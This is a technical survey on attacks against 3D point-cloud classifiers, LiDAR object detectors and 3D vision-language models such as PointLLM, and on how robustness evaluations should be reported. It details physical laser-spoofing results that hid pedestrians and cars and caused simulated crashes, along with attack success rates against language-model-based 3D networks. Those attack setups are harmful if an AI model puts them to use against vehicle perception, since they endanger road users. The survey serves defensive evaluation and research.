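A detector outputs a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence score. A small change to the scan can make a box disappear, create one on an empty road, or shift or rotate a correct one. A detector's pointwise robustness is therefore undefined until the evaluator decides which errors count.

Studies differ in when they count an object as hidden. Most measure the overlap between the predicted and true boxes, which is the volume they share divided by the total volume they cover. In the *ATLAS* benchmark, Zhang and colleagues count a car as hidden if no predicted box overlaps its true box by at least 0.7. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, count it as hidden only if no predicted box touches the true one. Suppose a detector places a four-metre car 80 cm too far away. The two boxes share 3.2 of the 4.8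 metres they cover, an overlap of 0.67, so the car counts as hidden under the *ATLAS* rule but not under Sato and colleagues' rule.

Chandorkar and colleagues ran white-box attacks on four detectors using the nuScenes driving data. They left out objects that the detector missed from the start, and counted a correct box as lost if its confidence fell below 0.15. PointPillars and PillarNeSt sort the points into vertical columns, while CenterPoint and FocalFormer3D use voxels. The table shows the percentage of its average precision that each detector lost. Average precision rewards finding objects and penalises false alarms. "Vulnerable" means pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

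| Detector | Cars, points added | Cars, deleted | Cars, shifted | Vulnerable, added | Vulnerable, deleted | Vulnerable, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 85.4 | 25.9 | 10.0 | 36.5 | 17.7 | 23.9 |
| PillarNeSt | 32.2 | 24.6 | 20.2 | 54.8 | 41.1 | 38.9 |
| CenterPoint | 3.9 | 15.1 | 65.5 | 21.9 | 31.7 | 85.8 |
| FocalFormer3D | 7.8 | 20.6 | 38.9 | 31.8 | 34.8 | 81.5 |

For cars, PointPillars was the most robust of the four to shifted points and by far the least robust to added ones. FocalFormer3D, which has a transformer, scored almost twice as high as PointPillars on unaltered scans (70.5 against 35.9), but its precision on cars fell by nearly as large a share when points were deleted. The three stronger detectors lost more on vulnerable road users than on cars under every attack in the table.

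A fifth attack, with black-box access, lowered the detectors' performance by at most 2.6%, and Chandorkar and colleagues conclude that the detectors are robust to black-box attacks. This repeats the earlier mistake with random removal. The white-box attacks had already found input changes that harm the same networks, so the small loss is probably due to a weak search or the attack's tight limit on how far points can move.

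Two of their observations could not have come from single-object tests. FocalFormer3D missed many objects under the shifting attack, which they attribute to its attention, because it lets altered points far from an object influence that object's features. When detectors still found an object, they often turned its box the wrong way. A planner that uses the box to predict a vehicle's path would then predict the wrong one.

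### Natural faults and the ranking of models

Corruption benchmarks simulate everyday faults at fixed strengths, without searching for the worst case. *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition Against Common Corruptions* (2022) introduced ModelNet40-C, which is 75 times the size of the test set it corrupts. *Benchmarking and Analyzing Point Cloud Classification under Corruptions* (2022) introduced ModelNet-C, the classification part of PointCloud-C. ModelNet-C applies seven faults: scaling, small rotations, jitter, and the addition or deletion of scattered or clustered points. Its rules forbid training on similar faults. ModelNet40-C allows such training if developers disclose it, so a high score on ModelNet40-C means less. *ModelNet40-E* (2025) is a successor that accounts for uncertainty.

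*Robo3D* (2023) tested models on driving scenes under eight faults, including fog, snow, wet ground and crosstalk between scanners. Its 34 models detect objects or label every point. According to *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (2025), KITTI-C applies 27 faults to scanner and camera data, each at five strengths. The Robo3D faults are still in use, for example in *Toward Robust LiDAR Semantic Segmentation for Real-World Deployment* (2026).

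These tests still use random point removal to model bad weather. *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (2026) simulates rain by deleting points at random and jittering the rest, and fog by deleting points with a probability that depends on distance. Such a test can estimate average accuracy in the rain, but not worst-case accuracy.

Benchmarks usually condense the results into a mean corruption error. For N faults i at strengths l, with the network's error E and a baseline network's error E₀, it is

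mCE = (1/N) · Σᵢ ( Σₗ E(i, l) / Σₗ E₀(i, l) )

The baseline for ModelNet-C is DGCNN, according to *Robustifying Point Cloud Networks by Refocusing* (2023), and lower scores are better. Suppose the baseline misclassifies 10% of objects with jitter and 40% with a missing region. One network gets 5% and 60% wrong, and another gets 15% and 20% wrong. Both score 1, although the first fails three times as often as the second when part of the object is missing.

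The deletion tests by Naderi and colleagues allow a small comparison between a natural fault and an attack. Of four networks, DGCNN ranked first and PointConv third after 200 random deletions, but they swapped places when the 200 deletions were chosen by saliency. The random test separated the top three by only 0.6 percentage points, too little to rank them reliably, whereas the attack separated them by almost 8.

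*ATLAS* makes a larger comparison, between two kinds of simulated attack on 195 drives from the Waymo dataset. One clears a sector around a target car, and the other injects a phantom car. The table gives success rates in per cent for six of the nine detectors Zhang and colleagues tested. Its phantom results are for the densest phantoms, parked at a fixed place on the road.

| Detector | Scans used | Average precision, no attack | Car missed, 20° sector | Car missed, 60° sector | Phantom accepted |
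|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 1 | 65.7 | 100 | 77 | 32 |
| LoGoNet, with cameras | 1 | 68.6 | 100 | 68 | 37 |
| DSVT, a transformer | 1 | 74.0 | 100 | 71 | 37 |
| CenterPoint, four scans | 4 | 69.1 | 94 | 59 | 45 |
| MSF | 8 | 74.4 | 99 | 54 | 54 |
| PTT | 32 | 74.9 | 99 | 50 | 50 |

The wider sector is the milder test because it leaves 10% of the points in place. Across all nine detectors, those that resisted removal better tended to accept more injected phantoms, and the two rankings were closely related (R² = 0.87). A single robustness score, such as one from a corruption benchmark, therefore can't rank these detectors correctly for both removal and injection.

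Zhang and colleagues suspect that detectors accept phantom cars because of how they are trained. Developers often add training examples by pasting cars from one scan into another, and these cars look much like injected ones. The evidence is indirect. When Zhang and colleagues gave one detector a memory of which places were occupied, it missed slightly fewer cars under removal but accepted more phantoms in five of six settings. Training the same detector without pasted cars would test the idea directly.

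A simpler explanation is that some detectors need less evidence to report a car. Sato and colleagues compared versions of PointPillars trained on five datasets. The versions trained on nuScenes and Lyft data still detected a car from ten randomly chosen points. They were generally harder to fool by removing points, but when injected points were scattered as they would be on newer scanners, these versions detected a nonexistent car in 100% and 90% of cases on average, compared with 16% for the Waymo version. Since all the versions share one network design, rankings of architectures may partly reflect differences in training data.

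Average precision barely reflects these failures. When PTT missed 99% of the targeted cars, its score over the whole dataset fell only from 74.9 to 71.4, because the attack hid one car at a time and only during part of each drive. The phantoms listed in the table did not lower its score at all.

### Making real objects vanish from a scan

Several groups have tested whether lasers aimed at a scanner can remove real objects from its data. *You Can't See Me* (2022) tested this with a moving vehicle, at speeds up to 5 km/h and distances up to 10 metres.

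Sato and colleagues then studied nine commercial scanners and reported removal results for seven. Interference removed 72–91% of the points in the affected region on four of them: Velodyne's VLP-16 and VLP-32c, Livox's Horizon and Intel's L515. It removed 25% on Robosense's Helios, but much more in the central part of the view, where vehicles appear. The test on Ouster's OS1-32 affected only 28 points because the team had no suitable laser, so the result doesn't show that the scanner is secure. Hesai's XT32, which uses a feature called pulse fingerprinting to check whether a returning pulse is its own, lost 2%.

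They also simulated a car driving at 40 km/h towards a stationary one, using the Apollo driving software. With the VLP-16, the VLP-32c and the Helios, the car crashed in all ten trials if removal began at 18 metres or more, but in only one of thirty trials if it began at 10 metres. With the XT32, the car didn't crash at any distance, even though interference had hidden the object from some detectors in up to 32% of single-scan tests.

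Pulse fingerprinting stopped being a reliable defence. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (2025), Sato, Suzuki and colleagues hid a parked car 12 metres from an XT32 in 98% of scans. They also tested a vehicle moving on a private road at up to 60 km/h, trying to hide a pedestrian standing beside the lane from up to 110 metres away. The table shows how often the detector missed the pedestrian at 60 km/h, in per cent. The "no attack" columns are 100 minus the published detection rate.

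| Distance to pedestrian | Horizon, no attack | Horizon, attack | Hesai AT128, no attack | AT128, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 50 | 85 | 68 | 27 |
| 10–20 m | 0 | 85 | 50 | 72 |
| 20–30 m | 0 | 96 | 51 | 50 |
| 30–40 m | 0 | 100 | 47 | 87 |
| 40–50 m | 11 | 100 | 30 | 100 |
| 50–60 m | 6 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 60–70 m | 24 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The Horizon results are strong evidence. At distances of 10 to 40 metres, the system always detected the pedestrian without interference and almost never with it. A car needs about 20 metres to brake from 60 km/h, not counting reaction time.

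The AT128 results are weaker than the reported success rates suggest. At 20–30 metres the detector missed the pedestrian about half the time with or without the attack, so the 50% success rate shows no effect. Below 10 metres the detector did better during the attack than without it, which suggests conditions differed between the runs.

In a final test, a vehicle running the Autoware driving software failed to detect an inflatable car and hit it at 5 km/h. This was the only crash of a real vehicle in these experiments. The software found objects by clustering nearby points, without a neural network, so the crash is better evidence about the scanner than about the robustness of 3D networks.

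Sato and colleagues estimate that about 95% of an object's points had to disappear before the detector missed it. *ATLAS* reports similar results, with CenterPoint missing 95% of target cars when a simulated attack removed 98% of the points, and 77% of them when it removed 90%. Detectors therefore tolerate a great deal of this kind of interference. The simulation deletes each point in the attacked sector independently with the same probability, so random removal at very high rates is a fair model of it.

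The simulated rates may not apply to every scanner. *ATLAS* uses the removal rates measured on the AT128, which still lost 90% of its points across a 60° sector, while the XT32 lost only 38%. The *ATLAS* simulation also uses Waymo scans, but none of the physical tests covered the scanners that Waymo builds for its own cars.

Defences against physical attacks need the same scrutiny as those for classifiers. *MirrorGuard* (2026) detects phantom points that mirrors create in a scan. On nine real recordings it removed 96.3% of the phantom points, and 98.3% of the points it removed were phantoms. In two ordinary drives it removed none of the 64,006 points on objects in the car's path. These are good results against an existing attack, but an attacker who knew how the detector worked might place the mirrors differently.

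### Occlusion by ordinary objects

A parked van or a lamp post hides a connected region of an object, while a deletion search such as ISO can remove points from anywhere on it. Because the search could also choose any connected region, the worst occlusion can't do more harm than the worst deletion of the same number of points. But practical searches don't find the worst deletion, so an occlusion could still do more damage than the best attack anyone has run. Real occlusions also tend to hide far more points than the smallest successful deletions remove.

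At least one network, modelled on the visual cortex, did far worse when the missing parts of its input were connected than when they were scattered. ModelNet-C makes this comparison easy for any classifier because one of its corruptions deletes points all over the object and another deletes clusters of neighbouring points. Both choose the points at random, so the clustered test measures robustness to typical occlusions rather than to the most harmful one.

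Detectors may also depend on different points from classifiers. Saliency attacks on CAD models tend to target outlying points such as chair legs and wing tips. Chandorkar and colleagues split each object's points into two roughly equal groups, one near the edges of its bounding box and one further in. In the most damaging combinations of detector and attack, deleting the inner points did more harm than deleting those near the edges. An attack tuned on chairs and aeroplanes is therefore a poor guide to which parts of a car a detector depends on in road scenes.

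The worst simple occlusion is easy to find, unlike the worst scattered deletion. If the obstruction is a rectangle in front of the scanner, with 2,500 possible positions and 100 possible sizes, a tester could run all 250,000 cases in 25 seconds at the 10,000 tests per second assumed earlier. The smallest rectangle that changes the network's answer is an exact minimum for that family of occlusions, up to the spacing of the grid. Running ISO on the same objects would show how much of ISO's advantage comes from scattering the deletions.

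Robustness can be measured exactly for sparse objects, even when the deleted points are scattered. The average pedestrian in nuScenes has about 12 points and therefore 4,096 subsets. A detector that processes ten scans a second could test them all in about seven minutes.

### Help from earlier scans and other sensors

Combining several scans can protect a detector against a brief fault. *ATLAS* includes a version of CenterPoint that combines four scans. With a 40° sector removed, it missed 47% of target cars after one attacked scan, compared with 95% for the single-scan version. After four attacked scans, it missed about 90%. Once a clean scan arrived, the rate dropped to about 15%, even though the other three scans in memory were still corrupted. Four scans last only 0.4 seconds, so combining them does not protect against a steady fault.

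The XT32 crash tests also show why single-scan errors differ from accidents. If a detector had an independent 32% chance of missing an object in each scan, it would miss it ten times in a row about once in 90,000 attempts. A steady obstruction or attack makes the misses correlated, as the 96–100% rates with the Horizon show.

LoGoNet, which combines camera images with laser scans, missed every target in the 20° sector even though the simulated attacks in *ATLAS* left the images untouched. This is only one detector, but *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) also reports that the camera-laser detectors it tested lose far more accuracy when the laser data are corrupted than when the images are. Such networks seem to rely on the laser scanner to locate objects and use the camera mainly to refine the result.

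Developers can train a network to work without one of its sensors. *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* describes a detector that trains without laser data a quarter of the time and without images another quarter. Its tests include a complete loss of laser data, so the detector has already trained on this kind of fault, as with the random dropout in PointNet++. Such training makes sense for known faults, but it doesn't protect against a scanner that keeps working and wrongly shows an empty road.

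Millimetre-wave radar is a further option because it tolerates fog, rain and snow better than laser sensors do. According to *Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment* (2026), such weather weakens the laser signal, adds clutter and thins out the points, and the usual remedies often fail once the shape is badly corrupted.

### Language models that read point clouds

The results for FocalFormer3D and DSVT show that transformers have not removed the problem in detectors. The newest group of 3D networks connects a pretrained point-cloud encoder to a language model, which names or describes the object. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of 3D Large Vision-Language Models*, Liu and Cheung (2026) attacked two of these networks, PointLLM and GPT4Point, which both use the Point-BERT encoder.

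Their more effective attack shifts the points to move the encoder's features away from the original features or towards those of another chosen object. It uses white-box access and penalises visible distortion. The table gives its success rates in per cent. Objaverse is a large collection of varied 3D objects.

| Model | ModelNet40, any wrong answer | ModelNet40, chosen answer | Objaverse, any wrong answer | Objaverse, chosen answer |
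|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointLLM | 85.4 | 14.1 | 91.4 | 15.5 |
| GPT4Point | 92.9 | 17.9 | 93.7 | 20.0 |

"Any wrong answer" means any category other than the true one. These rates overstate the attack's effect unless Liu and Cheung excluded objects that the models already misnamed before the attack. The captions give a clearer before-and-after comparison. GPT-4 scored them for agreement with a reference description. The attack lowered the average score from 48.4 to 9.9 out of 100 for GPT4Point and from 46.6 to 26.4 for PointLLM.

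The 14–20% success rates for chosen answers in the table are poor evidence of robustness. Liu and Cheung interpret them as greater resilience than image models have, but one of their own experiments suggests that the search was weak. When they removed every limit on how far the points could move, an attack on the models' final text still produced the chosen answer only 16–24% of the time. With no limit, an attacker could rearrange the points into the target object, and the model would name it as often as it normally does. When they altered the encoder's features directly, the rate rose to 49–85%. So the language model often gives the chosen answer when the features are altered, but the search over point positions fails to find clouds that produce such features.

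These experiments covered shifted points on single objects, but not deletions, black-box attacks or models that interpret whole scenes. Liu and Cheung note that in many scene-level models, gradients can't pass from the answer back to the points, which makes their method hard to apply. ISO needs no gradients, so a tester could adapt it to such a model if the model output a probability for the correct answer.

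### Do point-level tests exaggerate the danger or understate it?

There is good evidence that benchmark tests exaggerate the danger of an attacker deleting 32 chosen points, which would be very hard to do to a real scan. Sato and colleagues measured seven scanners and could inject a pattern of their choice into only one, the VLP-16, a model from 2016. On that scanner, points landed about 10 cm from their intended positions within a scan, and the whole pattern drifted by about 35 cm between scans, whereas the shifts that defeat classifiers can be as small as 2 cm on a four-metre car. The attacks that worked on the road removed nearly all the points instead of selected ones.

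But the same experiments show that an attacker doesn't need such precision. Even a classifier with excellent pointwise robustness can't recognize a pedestrian whose points have been removed. Detectors also report objects that aren't there, put bounding boxes in the wrong place and react to points elsewhere in the scene. Tests on isolated objects don't measure any of these errors. They understate the danger from deliberate interference because they leave out the attacks that are easiest to carry out.

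Whether natural faults are likely to remove the most harmful set of points depends on how many points an object has. Random loss will almost never remove the worst 32 points from a dense cloud of 2,048. But a pedestrian with 12 points has only 220 possible sets of three. If a scanner running at 20 scans a second lost three random points from that pedestrian in every scan, it would lose the most harmful set about once every 11 seconds.

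## What an evaluation should report before deployment

Two evaluations of the same 3D network can report accurate numbers and still reach opposite conclusions, because they differ in the input changes they allow, the effort spent searching, or how the results are summarised. Anyone deciding whether to deploy the network needs those details as well as the numbers. Reporting each item in the table would have exposed a mistake that researchers made or prevented a misreading of their results.

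| What to report | Problem it would have exposed |
|---|---|
| The threat, and the budget in centimetres, degrees or numbers of points | Budgets of 0.01 that stand for different distances in different papers |
| The smallest known change for every object, and how these sizes are distributed | Averages that hide a group of very fragile objects |
| Random and worst-case results for the same trained network | PointNet's early reputation for tolerating missing points |
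| Several attacks, keeping the smallest change for each object | Networks that one weak attack ranked in the wrong order |
| Attacks adapted to any defence | DUP-Net's 84.5% accuracy, which an adaptive attack reduced to zero |
| Search effort, and the result of doubling it | Searches of a few seconds described as verification |
| Certified lower bounds for the same objects | Failed attacks read as evidence of safety |
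| A check of every certificate against every attack | 3DVerifier's certified radius that exceeded a successful attack |
| Evidence that people still recognise the altered objects | A thinned bench that a person might misidentify too |
| Sample size and confidence intervals | Gaps of a few percentage points treated as real differences |

### The threat and its physical size

An evaluation should report how the software scaled the object, because the physical distance that a budget of 0.01 allows depends on it. Sun and colleagues use coordinates from −1 to 1. If a four-metre car fills that range, 0.01 is 2 cm. In a cube with sides of 1, which the SubAttack tests used, 0.01 is 4 cm for the same car.

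Scaling every object to the same size also gives small objects a smaller budget. On the scale from −1 to 1, 0.01 is 2 cm for the car but less than 1 cm for a pedestrian 1.7 metres tall. The KITTI scanner's distance error is 2 cm for both, so a test at 0.01 would cover that error for the car but not for the pedestrian.

Percentages of points have a similar problem. A 5% budget allows 102 deletions from a cloud of 2,048 points and about 13 from the average KITTI car, but none from the average nuScenes pedestrian. A report should therefore give the number of deleted points, their share of the cloud and the object's distance from the scanner.

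Carlini and colleagues ask researchers to state an attacker's goals and knowledge, because no experiment can disprove a robustness claim that leaves them unspecified. They give the example of malware detection, where users may care only about malicious programs that are classified as harmless. For a self-driving vehicle, mistaking a pedestrian for a plant is much worse than mistaking a truck for a car, so a report should count dangerous errors separately.

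### One result per object

Suppose one network fails on every object after 50 deletions, while another fails on half of its objects after 2 deletions and on the other half after 98. Both average 50 deletions, but percentiles show the difference, especially the low ones, which describe the most fragile objects.

Percentiles can also include failed attacks. Kim and colleagues' average of 36 moved points covers only the 89.4% of objects on which their attack succeeded. The other objects have no attack size to average, and leaving them out probably makes the network look more fragile than it is. A median can include them by ranking each failed attack as larger than any successful one.

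The reported perturbation sizes should come from several attacks. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) compared 102 attack implementations on image classifiers and kept the smallest successful change to each image. They scored each attack by how close it came to this combined result. The score compares areas under curves of accuracy against perturbation budget, but it is easy to compute from a list of objects and their perturbation sizes.

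In an example with four objects, the smallest known removals that succeed are 3, 8, 12 and 40 points. The scale ends at 40 because the combined attacks have succeeded on all four objects by then. Subtracting each removal from 40 gives 37, 32, 28 and 0, a total of 97. An attack that needs to remove 6, 8, 20 and 40 points gets 34, 32, 20 and 0, a total of 86, so its score is 86/97, or 0.89. A score of 1 would mean that no other attack in the comparison did better on any object, but it wouldn't show that the attack found the true minimum.

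Cinà and colleagues also limited the number of times each attack could run the network or compute a gradient, which is a fairer measure of effort than running time because it doesn't depend on the hardware. They found five bugs in the attack code and large differences between implementations of the same attack. The saliency attack on DGCNN did far more damage in one study than in another that deleted more points, which suggests that 3D evaluations have the same problem.

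### Signs that a search failed

Wicker and Kwiatkowska stopped ISO after a few seconds per object and did not report what more time would have achieved. Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of steps to see whether the attack improves. Suppose ISO removes a median of 31 points after 5 seconds, 24 after 10, 22 after 20 and 22 after 40. The 5-second figure would be too high, and running ISO for more than 20 seconds would not help much.

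A stable estimate can still be wrong, as in the four-point counterexample to ISO's second theorem. A different kind of search can reveal such an error when running ISO for longer would not.

*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) describes six signs that a gradient-based attack has gone wrong. Software can check for all six, and most have a close counterpart in the 3D evidence.

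| Sign of failure | 3D example |
|---|---|
| The gradient is zero or unavailable | DUP-Net's filter, which either keeps or deletes a point |
| The loss jumps between nearly identical inputs | A likely problem for attacks on votes over random subsets |
| The attack finds a success but returns something else | ISO's pseudocode, which discards a successful removal when it restarts |
| The attack stops while it is still improving | Short attacks on networks with median pooling |
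| The attack fools a stand-in model but not the full system | Attacks on PointNet that DUP-Net withstood |
| The attack fails even with no limit on the change | Attempts to make 3D language models give a chosen answer |

These faults can make a weak defence look robust. Defensive distillation, an image defence, kept 95% accuracy under attack in its original evaluation, but only 1% after Pintor and colleagues repaired the attack. They also found that the PGD code in the four most widely used Python attack libraries returned the last altered input, even when an earlier one had fooled the network.

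The test with no limit on the change would have raised doubts about random removal too. After 95% of the points were removed at random, Wicker and Kwiatkowska's PointNet still classified 60.2% of ModelNet10 objects correctly, whereas guessing among the ten classes would give about 10%.

Pintor and colleagues warn that a different attack may succeed even when none of the six signs appears. Adapting an attack to a defence also takes human judgement. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) re-evaluates thirteen image defences and describes the usual procedure, which is to study the defence for possible weaknesses, write a loss function that exploits them, choose a way to minimise it, and revise the loss function and the minimisation method after each attempt. A report should describe these attempts, including the unsuccessful ones, so readers can judge how hard the evaluators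 tried.

### Certificates and human judgement on the same objects

At a given budget, an object is certified if a certificate covers the whole budget, broken if an attack within the budget succeeds, and undecided otherwise. This classification works only if the evaluators compute the certificates and run the attacks on the same objects and the same system.

An evaluation should separately test whether people recognise the altered object. Sun and colleagues describe their attacked clouds as almost indistinguishable from the originals, but they support this with pictures rather than a study. In a simple study, participants would see original, randomly thinned and attacked clouds in mixed order and name each object. The randomly thinned clouds should have lost as many points as the attacked ones, so that the two differ only in which points were removed.

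Several people should judge each cloud, but small panels leave a lot of uncertainty. If all five people on a panel name an object correctly, the share of all people who would do so could still be as low as 55% at 95% confidence.

### How much 200 objects can show

Suppose an attack finds no failures in 200 randomly chosen objects. If the attack would succeed on a share p of all such objects, the chance of seeing none in the sample is (1 − p)²⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives

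p = 1 − 0.05^(1/200) ≈ 1.5%

If an evaluation finds no failures among 200 objects, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, at 95% confidence. This upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of objects tested.

| Failure rate to rule out | Objects needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

The calculation applies to each class separately. If only 20 of the 200 objects are pedestrians, a perfect result on them is still consistent with a true failure rate as high as about 14%.

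An upper bound on the failure rate assumes that the attack finds every vulnerable object in the test sample. If the attack detects only half of them, finding no failures among 200 objects is still consistent, at 95% confidence, with about 3% of all objects being vulnerable. Testing more objects does not correct for a weak attack, because it would miss failures in the larger sample too.

With 200 test objects, an accuracy near 50% has a 95% confidence interval about 14 percentage points wide. After ISO removed a quarter of the points, PointNet classified 99 of 200 KITTI objects correctly (49.5%), which gives an interval from about 43% to 56%. Even this interval may be too narrow, because Wicker and Kwiatkowska extracted the objects from driving sequences, where the same parked car can appear in many scans. Two hundred scans of 50 cars would contain less information than scans of 200 different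 cars.

When two networks are tested on the same objects, the comparison should use the objects on which their results differ. Suppose that, in a sample of 200 objects, only network A fails on 25 and only network B fails on 15. Network B's accuracy is 5 percentage points higher, but two equally robust networks would produce a split at least this uneven about 15% of the time.

### A worked report for 200 objects

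The following figures are invented. A classifier for road users receives clouds of 2,048 points, one cloud per object, and classifies each cloud by a vote over small random subsets of its points. The evaluators attack the whole voting system with ISO and a saliency search, and also count the random trials as attacks. The random column averages 100 draws per object. The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals from the Wilson method, a standard formula for percentages.

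| Points deleted | Correct, random removal | Correct, smallest attack per object | Certified correct | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0% |
| 10 | 90% | 84% (78–88) | 75% (69–80) | 9% |
| 50 | 89% | 70% (63–76) | 50% (43–57) | 20% |
| 100 | 88% | 56% (49–63) | 20% (15–26) | 36% |

The system misclassifies 20 of the 200 objects without any attack, and attacks with a budget of 50 points make it misclassify another 40. At the same budget, 100 objects are certified as robust and the remaining 40 are undecided. True worst-case accuracy on this sample is therefore between 50% and 70%.

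For all objects of this kind, the range is wider, from 43% (the lower end of the certified interval) to 76% (the upper end of the attack interval). Testing 2,000 objects instead of 200 would reduce the sampling error from about 7 percentage points to about 2 on each side. The 20-point gap between the attack and certified results would probably remain, because only better attacks or better proofs can close it.

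The evaluators should first examine the 12 objects that fail after ten deletions or fewer. Neither the random column nor the median reveals these failures, because deleting 100 points at random has little effect, and more than half of the objects that the system classifies correctly survive every attack with up to 100 deletions.

Keeping the smallest attack for each object matters here as well. At 100 deletions, ISO breaks 50 objects and the saliency search breaks 44, including 26 that both break. Random trials break no object that the other two methods miss. Accuracy would be 65% with ISO alone and 68% with the saliency search alone, but it falls to 56% when both are used.

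A report should also include one row per object. The five rows below come from an early draft of the same invented evaluation, before anyone had checked it for contradictions.

| Object | Largest certified removal | Smallest successful removal | People who recognised the thinned cloud | Status at 50 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 62 | 118 | 5 of 5 | Certified |
| Van | 31 | 74 | 5 of 5 | Undecided |
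| Pedestrian | 12 | 29 | 5 of 5 | Broken |
| Cyclist | 8 | 46 | 2 of 5 | Broken, but hard to recognise |
| Truck | 70 | 55 | 5 of 5 | Contradictory |

The truck's certificate covers any 70 deletions, yet an attack succeeded with 55. The averages don't show this contradiction, because the mean certified removal, about 37 points, is below the mean attack, about 64. The evaluators should run the system again on the attacked truck, with many more votes in case the first result came from a near-tie. If the attack still succeeds, the other certificates are suspect too.

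The network's answer for the cyclist changed, so the attack counts under the definition of pointwise robustness. It is less clear whether the new answer is a mistake that the system should have avoided. A report can give totals with and without the objects for which this is unclear.

### What general guidance adds

Most of these items also appear in the checklist by Carlini and colleagues. It omits sample size and human recognition, but it includes some points missing from the list above, such as how often a system abstains. A voting system that abstains on difficult point clouds could look very robust while also abstaining on many ordinary ones, so a report should show how the abstention threshold affects both robustness and the share of ordinary clouds left unclassified.

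Carlini and colleagues also ask researchers to release the code and the trained network they tested. In one review of image defences, the reviewers spent five times as long rebuilding the defences as attacking them. For point clouds, researchers should also release the altered inputs, so that a reader could check a disputed attack by running the network once.

Following the checklist doesn't guarantee a sound evaluation. Carlini and colleagues expect some useless defences to pass every item, and note that some of the best defences fail at least one. Pintor and colleagues report that the thirteen defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* appeared after this guidance, but that their evaluations still overstated robustness.

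### Standards

Four standards are particularly relevant. (In their names, ISO is the International Organization for Standardization, not the search algorithm.)

ISO/IEC 24029 deals directly with the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 (2021) surveys ways to assess it. Part 2 (2023) covers formal proofs and is the closest match for the certified column in the worked report.

ISO 21448 (2022) covers road-vehicle hazards that arise without a fault, for example when a sensor or algorithm reaches its limits. It distinguishes known hazardous situations from unknown ones, and an attack search is one way to find the unknown ones. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) addresses the safety of AI in road vehicles more generally.

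UL 4600 (third edition, 2023) requires the maker of an autonomous product to provide a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use.

None of these editions specifies how many deletions a network must withstand or sets a maximum failure rate under attack. Developers choose their own targets and must justify them. Later revisions may be more specific.

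### The EU's AI Act

The EU AI Act is no more precise. *Article 15* requires high-risk AI systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". It lists adversarial examples among the attacks that developers must address where appropriate, but sets no attack budget, test or pass mark. Developers must state accuracy figures in the instructions for use and, under Article 13, the level of robustness they tested. Unless a standard specifies something stricter, a manufacturer could meet these requirements as worded by reporting robustness to random removal.

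Article 15 also tells the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. Nolte, Rateike and Finck wrote *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a legal analysis, partly to inform that work. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems had appeared by then, and that it concerns quality management. Manufacturers who follow a harmonised standard are legally presumed to comply, but they still have no such standard for robustness.

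*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in the Official Journal of the European Union, changed the Act's timetable and cites late standards as one of the reasons. It dates from 8 July 2026 and took effect on 27 July. Article 15 now applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products listed in Annex I.

However, Article 15 does not apply directly to many of the machines that use 3D networks. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the amendments, includes a rule that exempts products under Section B of Annex I from most of the Act, including Article 15. Section B covers cars and drones. The Act affects these products through sector laws, such as the motor-vehicle regulation cited in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER XIII*, a law firm's copy of the final provisions. The Commission must take the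 AI requirements into account when it writes new technical rules under those laws.

Machinery is also no longer covered by the directly applicable rules. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) describes an imagined forklift whose AI fails to recognise a person and never triggers the emergency brake. Nobody can tell afterwards whether the sensors or the training data were at fault, because the system kept no record. The Commission has until August 2028 to add AI safeguards to the machinery rules.

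Even where Article 15 applies, two of the 2026 amendments can narrow it. One requires the Commission to specify, by August 2027, where equivalent product-safety laws can replace parts of the AI requirements. Under the other, a product that meets certain conditions of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, which include the clause on adversarial examples. Rules and standards that don't yet exist will determine whether developers of such products still have to test for harmful point removals.

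### Worst-case figures and accident risk

A safety engineer could object that none of the worst-case figures measures the risk of an accident, which depends on how often a harmful input occurs, how often the network then errs, and how often the rest of the vehicle fails to compensate. An attack shows only that a harmful input exists. Carlini and colleagues doubt that many people have a financial motive to attack self-driving cars, and accept that greater robustness may not justify a loss of ordinary accuracy when attacks are rare and their consequences mild.

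Provable training lowered PointNet's ordinary accuracy by 8 percentage points but guaranteed an accuracy of about 71% under the worst shift within the budget. If an ordinarily trained network's accuracy drops to zero under such a shift, the provably trained network makes fewer errors overall only when worst-case shifts affect more than about 10% of inputs. If an error under such a shift also does ten times as much harm as an ordinary error, the break-even point falls to about 1%.

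Random shifts that bad are surely much rarer, so the objection is right about networks chosen for average performance alone. But the same calculation requires both the frequency of harmful shifts and the worst-case accuracy. Without the worst-case accuracy, nobody could tell whether the break-even point was 1% or 50%.

Suppose a fleet of vehicles has 10,000 episodes of random point loss a year, 0.1% of which cause an error, and five episodes of deliberate laser interference, 98% of which cause an error. On average, random loss would cause 10 errors a year and interference about 5. A test that only removes points at random would miss the interference errors, which are a third of the total, although interference accounts for only about one episode in 2,000. The estimate for interference is also more likely to change, because attackers can become more active once they learn that a method works.

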